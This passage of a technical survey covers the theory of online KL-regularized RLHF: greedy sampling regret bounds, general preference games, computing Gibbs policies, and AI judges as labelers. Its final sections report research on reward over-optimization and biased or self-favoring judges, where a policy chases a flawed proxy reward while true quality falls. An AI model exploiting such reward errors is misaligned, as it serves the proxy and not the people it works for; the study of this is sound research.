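Every earlier policy assigns each response at least e^(−2η) times the probability that the new policy assigns it, so the proof doesn't need the eluder dimension to limit how often a model that fits past data well has large errors on new data.

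The size of the reward class still matters through log N. For linear rewards, log N (by a covering argument) and the eluder dimension are both roughly proportional to the number of features, so removing the eluder dimension reduces the dependence on that number from quadratic to linear. The improvement is much larger for a single ReLU neuron, whose eluder dimension is exponential in the number of inputs, while log N grows about linearly.

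### The price of a weak penalty

Both bounds for greedy sampling contain e^(2η), while the bound for BT-UCB is of order η·d·log(N·T/δ). If we ignore constants, the greedy bound of Wang and colleagues is the better one when the eluder dimension exceeds e^(2η)·log T. For T = 100,000, this threshold is:

| η | Eluder dimension above which the greedy bound is better |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 85 |
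| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 5.6 billion |

A linear reward on the 4,096 features of Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an eluder dimension of about 4,096, up to logarithmic factors, so the greedy bound would be better for η below about 2.9. At η = 10, the value Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments, it would be better only for a class with a far larger eluder dimension. Including the constants from the proofs raises the eluder dimension above which the greedy bound is better. With a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, this threshold rises from 85 to about 415 at η = 1.

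Even the better of two bounds is useless if it exceeds η/8 per round, the most regret that always playing the reference policy can incur. With T = 100,000, the same N and δ, and constants set to one, the greedy bound improves on this only for η below about 1.8. With the proof's actual constants, the improvement takes about 12 million rounds to appear even at η = 1.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. A small example, similar to the one Xie and colleagues gave for online DPO, shows that greedy sampling can't avoid some exponential factor. Suppose there are two responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0, and the reference policy generates the good one with probability e^(−η/2). The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and one that rates both responses at 0. These functions fit the data equally well until a duel compares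 the good response with the bad one, because a duel between two copies of the same response doesn't distinguish the functions.

If the learner breaks this tie the wrong way, it keeps sampling from the reference policy. The first informative duel then takes about ½·e^(η/2) rounds on average, which is 75 at η = 10, 11,000 at η = 20 and 240 million at η = 40. In each of those rounds the learner falls short by about 1/2. BT-UCB avoids the delay because it would immediately pair the bad response with the good one, which is the most uncertain opponent. The two methods differ only in how they choose the opponent, but sampling one from the reference policy is much easier than finding the most uncertain one.

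### Two sets of simulations

Wang and colleagues tested the trade-off on a small problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. The feedback was a numerical rating, so they compared KL-UCB with a greedy learner that samples one response per round. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000.

At small and moderate η, the greedy learner had much lower regret than KL-UCB. As η increased, the greedy policy became concentrated and could get stuck on inferior responses, and KL-UCB eventually did better. This pattern matches the theory, but greedy sampling did better than its bound implies. With only nine prompt–response pairs, the eluder dimension is at most about 60, so the bounds would put the crossover at about η = 1 or below.

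In an earlier simulation by Wu and colleagues, by contrast, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than the optimistic methods at η = 1, though they learned at similar rates. The simulation used comparisons, five-dimensional features and six responses, and the results are averages over five runs.

The size of the bonus may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues multiplied their uncertainty term by 0.3 or 0.5, whereas the KL-UCB formula gives a multiplier of about 15 in Wang and colleagues' setting if δ = 0.05. The two uncertainty terms aren't defined identically, but a large bonus makes the learner spend many rounds on responses it could already have ruled out. KL-UCB also explores with the policy whose regret counts, while BT-UCB explores with the second response. The result for ratings may therefore not carry over to comparisons, and neither simulation involves a language model.

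### Preferences that no reward can explain

Everything above assumes that each response has a hidden reward. Suppose instead that the labelers form three groups of equal size. The first ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each labeler is consistent, but if a random labeler judges each duel, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability two-thirds.

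A reward function would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. This fit implies that labelers are indifferent, although they have clear preferences in every duel, and more data doesn't correct the error.

The *general preference model* has no reward function and directly models P(a beats b), the probability that response a is preferred to response b. It requires only that P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) add up to 1. The learner fits a function of two responses, again by maximum likelihood, and realizability means that the true preference function belongs to the learner's function class.

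In a cycle, every response loses to some other response, so none is the best. A policy that always writes C would do well against a model that usually writes A, but it would lose to B two times in three. The goal is therefore a policy that no opponent can exploit.

### A game in which both players pay the penalty

Munos and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, helped to popularize a formulation of this problem as a game. One player chooses a policy π¹ and the other a policy π². The first player tries to maximize, and the second to minimize,

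J(π¹, π²) = P(π¹ beats π²) − (1/η)·KL(π¹‖π_ref) + (1/η)·KL(π²‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. Each player wants to win but pays for moving away from the reference policy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. This game has exactly one, and both players use the same policy π* in it. They then win equally often and their penalties cancel, so the value of the game is 1/2.

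Against a fixed opponent, a player has an ordinary penalized problem in which the reward of a response is its chance of winning. The equilibrium therefore satisfies

π*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·exp(η·P(a beats π*)),

as Wu and colleagues show. This is a Gibbs policy whose "reward" depends on the policy itself. Win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the limit on the ratio still holds: the equilibrium is within a factor e^η of the reference policy.

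For the cycle above, let the reference policy write A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Solving the equation numerically gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Equilibrium at η = 2 | 0.714 | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| Equilibrium at η = 10 | 0.622 | 0.121 | 0.257 |
| Equilibrium without a penalty | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

C gains because it beats A, the most common response, while B becomes rarer because it loses to A. As C becomes more common, B wins more often, which keeps C from taking over.

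Regret in this setting measures how exploitable a policy is. The shortfall of π¹ is 1/2 minus its value against its strongest opponent, with both penalties included. At η = 10, the reference policy has a shortfall of 0.012, while a policy that always writes C has a shortfall of 0.256, part of which is the KL penalty for leaving the reference policy.

### From √T to log T

Ye and colleagues (2024) studied how to learn this equilibrium from comparisons in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. Their online algorithm resembles the 2023 algorithm of Xiong and colleagues. One policy plays the equilibrium of the fitted preferences, and a second, the enhancer, supplies opponents against which the outcome is uncertain. According to Wu and colleagues, the algorithm needs about 1/ε² comparisons, which corresponds to regret of order √T. The enhancer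 is hard to compute, so in practice Ye and colleagues used the winner of a small tournament between sampled responses.

Greedy sampling works without an enhancer. The learner fits P, computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, and draws its first response from the equilibrium policy and its second from π_ref. Wu and colleagues proved that this method's regret grows only logarithmically, the first such result for general preferences.

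The proof is harder than with a reward, because an error in P has two effects. It changes how the learner scores responses against a given opponent, and it also changes which opponent the learner prepares for. Wu and colleagues bound these effects separately and use the e^η limit many times to move from one policy to another. The factors multiply, and the full bound is of order

(η·e^(3η) + η³·e^(9η))·d·log(N·T/δ).

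Wang and colleagues found a shorter route. Let π̂ be the learner's policy, π̃ the opponent that does best against it, and G the shortfall. As with a reward, the shortfall is exactly a KL divergence:

G = (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π̃).

If π̂ and π̃ are far apart, then, G must be large. On the other hand, π̂ would be unexploitable if the fitted preferences were correct, so G is at most the error in the fitted preferences, weighted by the difference between the two policies. Let S be the mean squared error in P for duels between π̂ and the reference policy. The first fact limits the difference between the policies to about √(2η·e^η·G), in a suitable norm, and the second then gives

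G ≤ √(2η·e^η·G)·√S, and therefore G ≤ 2η·e^η·S.

From here, there are two ways to bound the sum of S over all rounds. One uses the eluder dimension and adds no further exponential factor. The other compares the current policy with earlier ones, as in the three-step proof, and adds a factor of e^(2η). The table gives the η-dependent factor in each result, omitting constants.

| Result | Factor in η | At η = 1 | At η = 10 | Multiplies |
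|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, greedy | η·e^(3η) + η³·e^(9η) | 8,100 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | d·log(N·T/δ) |
| Wang and colleagues, greedy | η·e^η | 2.7 | 220,000 | d·log(N·T/δ) |
| Wang and colleagues, greedy, no eluder dimension | η·e^(3η) | 20 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | log T·log(N·T/δ) |
| Wang and colleagues, GP-UCB | η | 1 | 10 | d·log(N·T/δ) |

GP-UCB is the counterpart of BT-UCB for general preferences. It draws the first response from the equilibrium of the fitted game and picks the opponent that makes the outcome most uncertain. The learner doesn't add a bonus to the win probabilities, because P(a beats b) and P(b beats a) might then no longer sum to 1. When η is large, a second bound of order √(dT) applies instead, as it does with a reward function.

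### Preferences built from features

A general table of win probabilities needs a separate number for every pair of responses. Lee and colleagues use a more compact model in which each response has a vector φ of d features and

P(a beats b) = μ(φ(a)ᵀ·Θ·φ(b)).

Here μ is an increasing function such as the logistic, and Θ is a matrix that changes sign when transposed. Swapping the two responses therefore changes the sign of the score, so the two probabilities add up to 1.

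Two features are enough to produce the cycle of A, B and C. Suppose the responses are unit vectors in the plane, each rotated 120° from the one before, and Θ is the 2 × 2 matrix with 0.8 in the upper right corner, −0.8 in the lower left and zeros on the diagonal. The score of a against b is then 0.8 times the sine of the angle from a to b. For each winning pair this is about 0.69, which the logistic function converts to a win probability of 2/3.

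Their version of greedy sampling also draws its first response from the equilibrium of the fitted game. It draws the second from an exploration policy that covers every feature direction, instead of from the reference policy, so their logarithmic bound contains 1/C_min instead of an exponential factor in η. A second bound, of order d²·√(T/C_min), holds for any η.

This second bound matters to developers who want the highest win rate, with no penalty. Lee and colleagues show that Wu and colleagues' bound can't give a useful guarantee for that goal. Ignoring the penalty when judging the policy adds a term proportional to T/η to the bound. To keep this term below T^(1−γ) for some γ > 0, η must grow at least like T^γ, and e^η then grows faster than any power of T.

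Often only a few combinations of features matter, so Θ has a low rank 2r. Lee and colleagues exploit this with a second algorithm, *explore-then-commit*. For a fixed number of rounds, the learner draws both responses from the exploration policy. It then fits Θ with a penalty that favors low rank, computes the equilibrium once and uses it for all remaining rounds. With the right amount of exploration, the regret is of order √(η·r·T)/C_min².

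That grows faster in T than log² T, but it can be the better guarantee for a long time. With d = 10, r = 1, η = 10, the best possible C_min of 1/10 and constants set to one, the explore-then-commit bound falls below one unit of regret per round after 100,000 rounds, while the logarithmic bound takes about 300 million. Explore-then-commit is also closer to how developers work, since it updates the policy only once.

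Low rank helps less in an analysis based on the eluder dimension. Lee and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of this class can be of order d² even at the lowest rank, because a new duel can always test a pair of features that earlier duels left out, while log N grows only like d·r. Wang and colleagues' bound without the eluder dimension should therefore suit this model well when the penalty is strong. With a covering argument, their bound for this model contains d·r, whereas Wu and colleagues' bound contains d³·r.

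### The response that regret leaves out

Regret in all these results counts only the policy that generates the first response. Lee and colleagues trace this convention to work on two-player games in which a learner practices against itself and only the first player's policy matters in the end.

A user who reads both responses may care about the quality of both. In the three-response example from the beginning, with known rewards and η = 10, the reference policy falls 0.571 short of the optimum. If regret were averaged over both responses, as in the definition of Dudík and colleagues, greedy sampling would lose at least 0.285 per round, or 28,500 over 100,000 rounds. Its regret would therefore grow in proportion to T, however good the first policy became.

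With this method, half of the responses people compare come from an older model. Paid labelers can accept this, since reading weak responses is part of their job, but it is harder to justify when a company collects comparisons from users of a live product. BT-UCB and GP-UCB may be worse for these users, because these algorithms can select gibberish as the opposing response.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the learner can avoid this loss by drawing both responses from its current policy, as Asghari and colleagues did in their experiments. The three-step proof needs only a small change. The shortfall depends on the variance of the reward error under π′, which is at most e^(2η) times the variance under any earlier policy. The variance under a policy is half the mean squared difference between the errors of two independent responses from it, and comparisons of such pairs measure that difference.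 The regret for both responses together is therefore still of order η·e^(2η)·log T·log(N·T/δ). With general preferences, the same change adds at most another factor of e^η.

Xie and colleagues gave an example in which online DPO draws both responses from the current policy but still needs an amount of data that grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

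## Can the Gibbs policy be computed?

Greedy sampling needs no bonus and no search for an uncertain opponent, but like most of the algorithms described so far, it assumes two subroutines. One computes the exact maximum-likelihood fit of the reward or preference function to the comparisons. The other, the policy improvement oracle, returns the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward. Zhao and colleagues (2024) assume this oracle "to simplify the analysis".

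The first subroutine is easier. With linear rewards it is a logistic regression, a convex problem that standard methods solve to any accuracy. One-pass methods reduce the computation further. The implementation in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* needs only approximate products with the matrix of 17 million entries, so it doesn't build the matrix. Nobody can certify that a deep network has reached the best fit, but if the fit's log-likelihood is within ξ of the maximum, the bound on the squared errors over past comparisons grows only by an amount proportional to ξ.

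The second subroutine is harder, even when the learner knows the reward perfectly.

### Looking ahead to the end of the response

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so no computer can add up the normalizing sum Z. Z is only part of the problem, though, because a language model also has to write the response from left to right. Let V(s) be the average of exp(η r) over all the ways in which the reference model might complete a partial response s. Adding up the Gibbs probabilities of all those completions shows that the Gibbs policy picks the next token w with probability

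π*(w|s) = π_ref(w|s)·V(s followed by w)/V(s).

Z itself is V for the empty response. Each token therefore depends on a forecast of everything that could follow it.

Suppose responses have two tokens, the reference model writes A or B with equal probability for each token, and only BB has a reward of 1, while all other responses have a reward of 0. At η = 2, V(A) is 1 and V(B) is (1 + e²)/2 ≈ 4.19. The Gibbs policy therefore starts with B 81% of the time, although B has no reward by itself.

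A simple reward doesn't guarantee a simple V. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves that when the reward is a sum of linear scores, one per token, the Gibbs policy can lie outside the class of models that adjust each next-token distribution by a linear score. So even if the reward is realizable, the policy class may not contain the optimum.

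### Training toward the Gibbs policy

PPO approaches the Gibbs policy by trial and error. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, the model samples responses, receives the reward model's score with a KL penalty, and updates in limited steps. The score for a response a is

r(a) − (1/η)·log[π(a)/π_ref(a)],

and its average over the policy's own responses is the regularized objective. PPO usually also trains a value network to predict how a partial response will turn out. At the optimum, the right prediction is (1/η)·log V(s), leaving aside penalties already paid, so this network learns the forecast that the exact formula requires. Xiong and colleagues complain that PPO is unstable and sensitive to its settings. It also has to keep a reward model, a value network and a reference model in memory, each potentially as large as the policy.

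To test whether training has reached the Gibbs policy, one can check whether every response has the same penalized score, (1/η)·log Z. In the three-response example at η = 2, A, B and C each score 0.342 under the Gibbs policy, but 0, 0.5 and 1 under the reference policy. But the test can miss responses that the policy no longer generates, and the coverage collapse constructed by Huang, Jiang and colleagues shows that gradient steps can take exponentially long to bring such responses back.

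DPO on fresh pairs replaces trial and error with a fitting problem. With unlimited pairs that cover every response, the exact minimizer of the DPO loss is the Gibbs policy. Training speed depends on which pairs the learner uses.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) bounds this speed for gradient descent when every response has its own adjustable score and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bounds apply to the gap between the true reward difference of two responses and the difference that the policy implies. After T steps, the gap is at most 0.588^T when both responses are sampled uniformly, and at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the paper's mixed sampler. These bounds guarantee a gap below one in a million after 27 steps with uniform sampling and after 5 steps with the mixed sampler.

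The difference comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve, where a reward error has little effect on the predicted win probability and hence on DPO's gradient. The mixed sampler therefore adds pairs of one response the policy has made more likely and one it has made less likely. In the right proportion, these pairs cancel the flattening, so each step roughly squares the remaining error.

This rate requires exact gradients over all pairs of responses. When the gradients have noise of size σ, the error is guaranteed to fall to about 14σ after log(1/σ) steps, so noise soon limits the accuracy. With a language model, uniform sampling would also produce gibberish. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues instead start from the current policy and shift it by combining its next-token scores with those of the reference model.

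After three rounds on a safety dataset, their model beat the starting model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for ordinary on-policy DPO. On a second dataset, the win rates were 84.4% and 83.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points for the on-policy runs. The reward model that labeled the pairs also judged the results, so the evidence for a practical gain is weak.

### Best-of-n as a substitute

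A developer can also change the output distribution without training the model, by sampling n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. The table compares this method with the Gibbs policy in the three-response example.

| Policy | A | B | C | Regularized value at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.490 | 0.320 | 0.190 | 0.301 |
| Best of 3 | 0.343 | 0.386 | 0.271 | 0.324 |
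| Best of 4 | 0.240 | 0.416 | 0.344 | 0.316 |
| Gibbs policy | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 0.342 |

Best-of-3 comes closest to the Gibbs policy, but it returns B too often and C too rarely. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so raising C's reward from 1 to 2 would not change its output distribution, but it would shift the Gibbs policy strongly toward C.

Best-of-n also can't move far from the original model. It makes no response more than n times as likely as before, and Xiong and colleagues cite a limit of log n − (n − 1)/n on its KL from that model, which is about 1.8 for n = 16. They mention that PPO can reach a KL above 25, which best-of-n could match only with about 200 billion samples per prompt. They use best-of-n more modestly, as a stand-in for the enhancer.

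Increasing n can make results worse, because the reward model has errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested best-of-n on grade-school mathematics problems. As n grew, accuracy rose and then fell while the reward model's scores stayed high. They prove that a well-chosen n gives the best possible result under a strict coverage condition, but that best-of-n can fall short of the optimum under weaker coverage. They also prove that performance gets worse beyond a critical n. Their alternative uses rejection sampling to impose a chi-squared penalty, and extra samples don't make it worse.

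### Rejection sampling, at once and in steps

Rejection sampling can produce exact samples from the Gibbs policy without computing Z. Let R be the highest possible reward for the prompt. The learner draws a response a from the reference model, accepts it with probability exp(−η(R − r(a))), and otherwise draws again. Responses with higher rewards are accepted more often, in the proportion the Gibbs policy requires.

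Rejection sampling takes an average of exp(ηR)/Z draws per accepted response. If some response has reward R, this average is also the largest ratio of π* to π_ref, so it equals the single-policy coverage coefficient. In the three-response example, the average is 3.7 draws at η = 2 and 9.9 at η = 10.

Xiong and colleagues give an example with a much lower acceptance rate. Their penalty weight is 0.1, so η = 10, and the reward gap between the best response and a typical one is 1. The acceptance rate is then e^(−10), or about 0.000045, which means roughly 22,000 draws for each accepted response. Their "typical" reward is the logarithm of the average of exp(η r), divided by η, so a few good responses would raise it considerably. If the reference model wrote the best response one time in ten, at least 10% of draws would be accepted. Developers usually fix both the number of candidates and the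 number they accept, so when the acceptance rate is very low, the responses they keep no longer follow the Gibbs policy.

With rewards between 0 and 1, exact sampling takes at most e^η draws on average, a limit that Foster and colleagues state for the coverage coefficient. At η = 1, that is about 2.7 draws. Exact sampling therefore needs few draws when η is small, which is also when the guarantees for greedy sampling are strongest.

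For weaker penalties, Xiong and colleagues propose approaching the target through a series of weaker rewards. Their example would take eleven steps. The first targets the Gibbs policy for η = 10/11, the second targets the one for η = 20/11, and so on up to η = 10. Each step raises η by only 10/11, so its acceptance rate is at least e^(−10/11), or about 0.40. Their general formula guarantees a rate above 0.367 per step.

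Applying eleven such filters in a row would not reduce the number of candidates needed, since 0.40 to the eleventh power is again about 0.00004. Training a new model on each step's accepted responses and drawing the next candidates from that model does reduce it. To collect 10,000 accepted responses at every step, the learner needs about 270,000 candidates in total, compared with 220 million for 10,000 responses in a single step. But it has to train at every step, and each model's errors carry over to the next. If one of these models stops generating a good response, later steps can't recover it, because filtering only selects among responses the model generates.

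This is the idea behind multi-step RSO, which did better than the single-step version in the experiments of Xiong and colleagues.

### Few labels but many samples

Foster and colleagues study whether a better method could avoid computation that depends on coverage. In their model, the learner can access the language model only by sampling. With the *weak* oracle, it submits a prompt and receives a response from the reference model, along with the response's features. With the *strong* oracle, it can also sample from the Gibbs policy for any linear reward it specifies. They count labels and samples separately. The feedback is numerical, but they say their algorithms extend readily to comparisons.

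Labels and samples behave very differently. XPO needs about d²/ε² labels in this setting, however badly the reference model covers good responses. But Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm, even with the strong oracle, must on some problems either label at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw at least on the order of

min{exp(d/(2η²)), exp(η/2), C}

samples, where C is the single-policy coverage coefficient and rewards have a range of 1. For η = 20, d = 8,000 and a large C, that is about 22,000 samples. In their construction, a single prompt has one good response that the reference model rarely writes. The learner can sample until the response turns up, or it can guess a reward that makes it likely, but in d dimensions there are exponentially many directions to try.

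Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, keeps the number of labels small and comes close to this limit on samples:

1. For each prompt, draw many pairs from the reference model, and request labels only for a pair whose difference in features is still uncertain.
2. Fit a linear reward to all labeled pairs.
3. For a new prompt, draw one response from the reference model. Draw the other by rejection sampling from the Gibbs policy for a *truncated* reward, which treats two responses as equally good whenever their difference is uncertain.
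4. Label this pair, and repeat from step 2.

The elliptical potential argument limits the number of labels in step 1, no matter how many pairs the learner draws. Truncation prevents rejection sampling from running almost indefinitely, which could happen if a wrong estimate assigned a very high reward to an extremely rare response.

When ε is below 1/η, SpannerSampling needs about η·d²/ε labels, with no factor for coverage. The number of samples is about C·η² times the square of the number of labels. With η = d = 10, ε = 0.01 and C = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 labels and 10¹⁴ samples. Both numbers are polynomial, so the algorithm is efficient in theory, but nobody could run it at this size. The final policy is also slow to run because it answers each new prompt by rejection sampling. With the paper's constants, this takes roughly 300,000 draws per answer, nearly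 all to estimate the normalizing constant.

Foster and colleagues also prove that a better training loss can't replace this work at sampling time. Online DPO and XPO explore only with policies from the class that they train. Under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no such method can use polynomially many labels and run in polynomial time for linear rewards, even if the running time can grow polynomially in e^η. The proof encodes a hard logic problem in the features. Unless the learner solves it, every policy in the class almost always outputs one useless response. This answers a question that Xie and colleagues left open about XPO, but it is a worst-case result, and the problem may be much easier with real features.

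### Exploring partial responses

Sampling takes far fewer draws if the learner can judge a response before it is complete. Suppose the optimal policy makes each token of a 100-token response at most twice as likely as the reference model does. The complete response can still be up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely. But a learner that knew V could apply rejection sampling to one token at a time, which would take about two draws per token, or 200 in total.

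Foster and colleagues turn this into a learning algorithm that works backward from the last token to the first. At each position, it collects a small set of informative partial responses, restarts generation from them, and fits the adjustment to the next token. Its running time is polynomial in the coverage of single tokens rather than complete responses. The same method works with longer pieces of text, such as the lemmas of a mathematical proof.

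However, it requires the optimal policy to be a linear adjustment of the reference model at every token, and linear rewards don't guarantee this. Its polynomial bounds are also much worse than those for SpannerSampling, and Foster and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

### How the error enters the guarantees

In practice the learner uses some policy π in place of the exact Gibbs policy π̂ for its fitted reward. Under that reward, π loses regularized value κ = (1/η)·KL(π‖π̂) relative to π̂. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses this identity. In the policy-error lemma of 2023, using π instead of π̂ adds κ to the shortfall.

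For the squared-error bounds, let w be the range of the reward error over all responses to a prompt. With the exact policy, the shortfall is at most ηw²/8. Replacing π̂ by π costs κ under the fitted reward, plus at most w·√(ηκ/2) for the difference between the fitted and true rewards, by Pinsker's inequality. The three terms form a perfect square:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (√(ηw²/8) + √κ)².

If each source of error alone would cause a loss of 0.01, the two together cause a loss of at most 0.04. The fast rate therefore holds until the statistical error falls to about κ, and then the policy stops improving. But regret adds up the losses from every round. If κ stays at 0.01, regret reaches 1,000 after 100,000 rounds even with a perfect reward estimate, so logarithmic regret requires κ to shrink roughly like 1/t.

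A policy can look close to π̂ and still have a large κ. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that a policy within ε of the optimum in total variation, the largest difference in probability for any set of responses, can have an infinite KL if it sometimes produces a response that the reference model never does. A language model gives every response some probability, so the KL is finite, but the penalty can still be large. At η = 10, putting 1% of the probability on a response with reference probability e⁻⁷⁰ adds about 0.065 to the KL penalty, while it lowers the expected reward by at most 0.01.

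Several things can cause the error. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a model toward a Gibbs target, and its bound has separate terms for how well the model class can fit the target, how exactly training minimizes the loss, and how well a finite class approximates an infinite one.

A poor approximation can also degrade the data the learner collects. BT-UCB tolerates this best, because its proof holds no matter which policy generates the first response. But it still has to find the most uncertain opponent.

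Zhao and colleagues' proof for KL-UCB uses the exact formula for the policy, but it can be adapted to allow small errors. Any policy that gives every response nonzero probability is the exact Gibbs policy for an implied reward, (1/η)·log(π/π_ref). If this implied reward is within ζ of the intended one, up to a constant, the same proof gives extra regret of order η·T·ζ². Hong and colleagues prove a term of the same form for a reward class that approximates the true reward to within ζ, but they still assume exact subroutines. The errors must be very small. At η = 10, a ζ of 0.05 allows an error of 0.5 in the log-probability of a complete response, which is 0.001 per token for 500 tokens if the errors all have the same sign.

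Greedy sampling is more fragile because it relies on every response keeping enough of its Gibbs probability, which a small κ doesn't ensure. At η = 10, a policy that drops a response with 1% probability under π̂ loses only 0.001 in value. If the fitted reward underrates that response, the learner may never sample it again. The proof by Wang and colleagues still works if π gives every response at least 1/c of its Gibbs probability, but the factor e^(2η) becomes c·e^(2η). Exact rejection sampling meets this condition with c = 1. A high regularized value doesn't establish any such c for a network trained with PPO or DPO.

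## Reward models and AI judges in place of people

The guarantees assume that each label is drawn from the preferences that developers care about, usually those of people. In many online pipelines, a trained reward model or a prompted language model supplies the labels instead. If those labels reflect different preferences, a learner can produce the wrong model even when it computes every Gibbs policy exactly.

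### Who labels the new responses

The simplest substitute for human labelers is a reward model that stays fixed during training, so its errors go uncorrected. Dong and colleagues' open recipe uses one. Anthropic and Meta updated their reward models with new human comparisons between rounds, so people also labeled responses that the previous reward model had scored too highly.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with a separate language model that acts as a judge. At each training step, the current policy generates two responses, the judge picks one, and one gradient step on DPO or a similar loss updates the policy. Developers can change which responses the judge favors by editing its instructions. When the instructions called for "helpful and very short" answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens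 to 40, but human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5.

A model can also judge itself. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy and the reward model, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 acts as an expert whose written comments inform the grading. Guo and colleagues think self-judging is promising because choosing between two answers is a different task from writing one.

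### Convergence to the judge's optimum

Suppose that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r_H, and the judge's choices follow it with reward r_J. The learner sees only the judge's labels, so the guarantees hold with r_J as the true reward. The policy converges to the judge's Gibbs policy π_J. By people's standards, it falls short of their own Gibbs policy π_H by

(1/η)·KL(π_J‖π_H).

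Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, measure loss in the same way.

The squared-error decomposition of 2024 bounds this gap. Let Δ = r_J − r_H be the judge's error. The gap is at most η times the mean square of Δ under some policy between π_H and π_J. If the root-mean-square error under these policies is 0.1 and η = 10, the bound is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, however many labels the developer buys. The exact formula contains a factor of one half, so the gap is at most 0.05 if the standard deviation of Δ stays at or below 0.1 along the whole path between the two policies. A gap of 0.05 adds 5,000 to the regret measured with r_H over 100,000 rounds, even if the regret measured with r_J grows only logarithmically.

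If a judge overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the error cancels and does no harm, but an error that favors length does not cancel. Suppose that a judge adds 0.001 to the reward for each token, and that response lengths under π_H follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, independent of quality. When two equally good answers differ by 100 tokens, the judge picks the longer one 52.5% of the time, a bias that few auditors would notice. But at η = 10, every extra 100 tokens multiplies a response's relative probability by e. The average response becomes 100 tokens longer, and the suboptimality gap in the KL-regularized objective is exactly 0.05.

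Judges can also be too consistent, which inflates the scale of the fitted reward. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, the reward difference is 0.41. If the judge picks the same winner 99 times in 100, the fitted difference is 4.6, which has the same effect as raising η from 10 to about 113. If the judge never varies, no finite reward fits best, so the fitted policy can end up far from the reference despite the penalty.

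Self-judging adds a further problem, because r_J changes whenever the policy does. Suppose that a model adds c·log π(a) to the reward of its own response a, so that it slightly favors what it is already likely to write. If each round computes the Gibbs policy for the latest judge, the policy settles at a distribution proportional to

[π_ref(a)·exp(η r_H(a))]^(1/(1−ηc)),

provided that ηc is below 1. At η = 10 and c = 0.05, this squares the intended probabilities before normalizing them. At c = 0.1 or above, the policy collapses onto a single response, even though at c = 0.1 a response that is twice as likely as another gains only 0.07 in reward.

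### Reward over-optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy optimizes an imperfect reward model. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, using 90,000 comparisons for most of them. As a policy optimized a proxy, the gold model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

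With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

d·(c₁ − c₂·log d) for reinforcement learning and d·(c₁ − c₂·d) for best-of-n,

where the constants c₁ and c₂ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = c₁/(2c₂). The team chose its formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

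If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy's score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that some of the errors must not fit this description. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

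DPO has no separate reward model, but it also over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the over-optimization formula from reinforcement learning also fits the win rates of DPO-type methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for length didn't stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length bias is probably not the main cause.

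Updating the reward model helps more. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, a seven-billion-parameter gold model labeled new responses to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but every design tested still showed a little after the fourth. The KL weight was 0.0001 (η = 10,000), so the penalty did little to restrain the policy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. A policy with KL at most K, trained on M comparisons, can improve the average reward by at most

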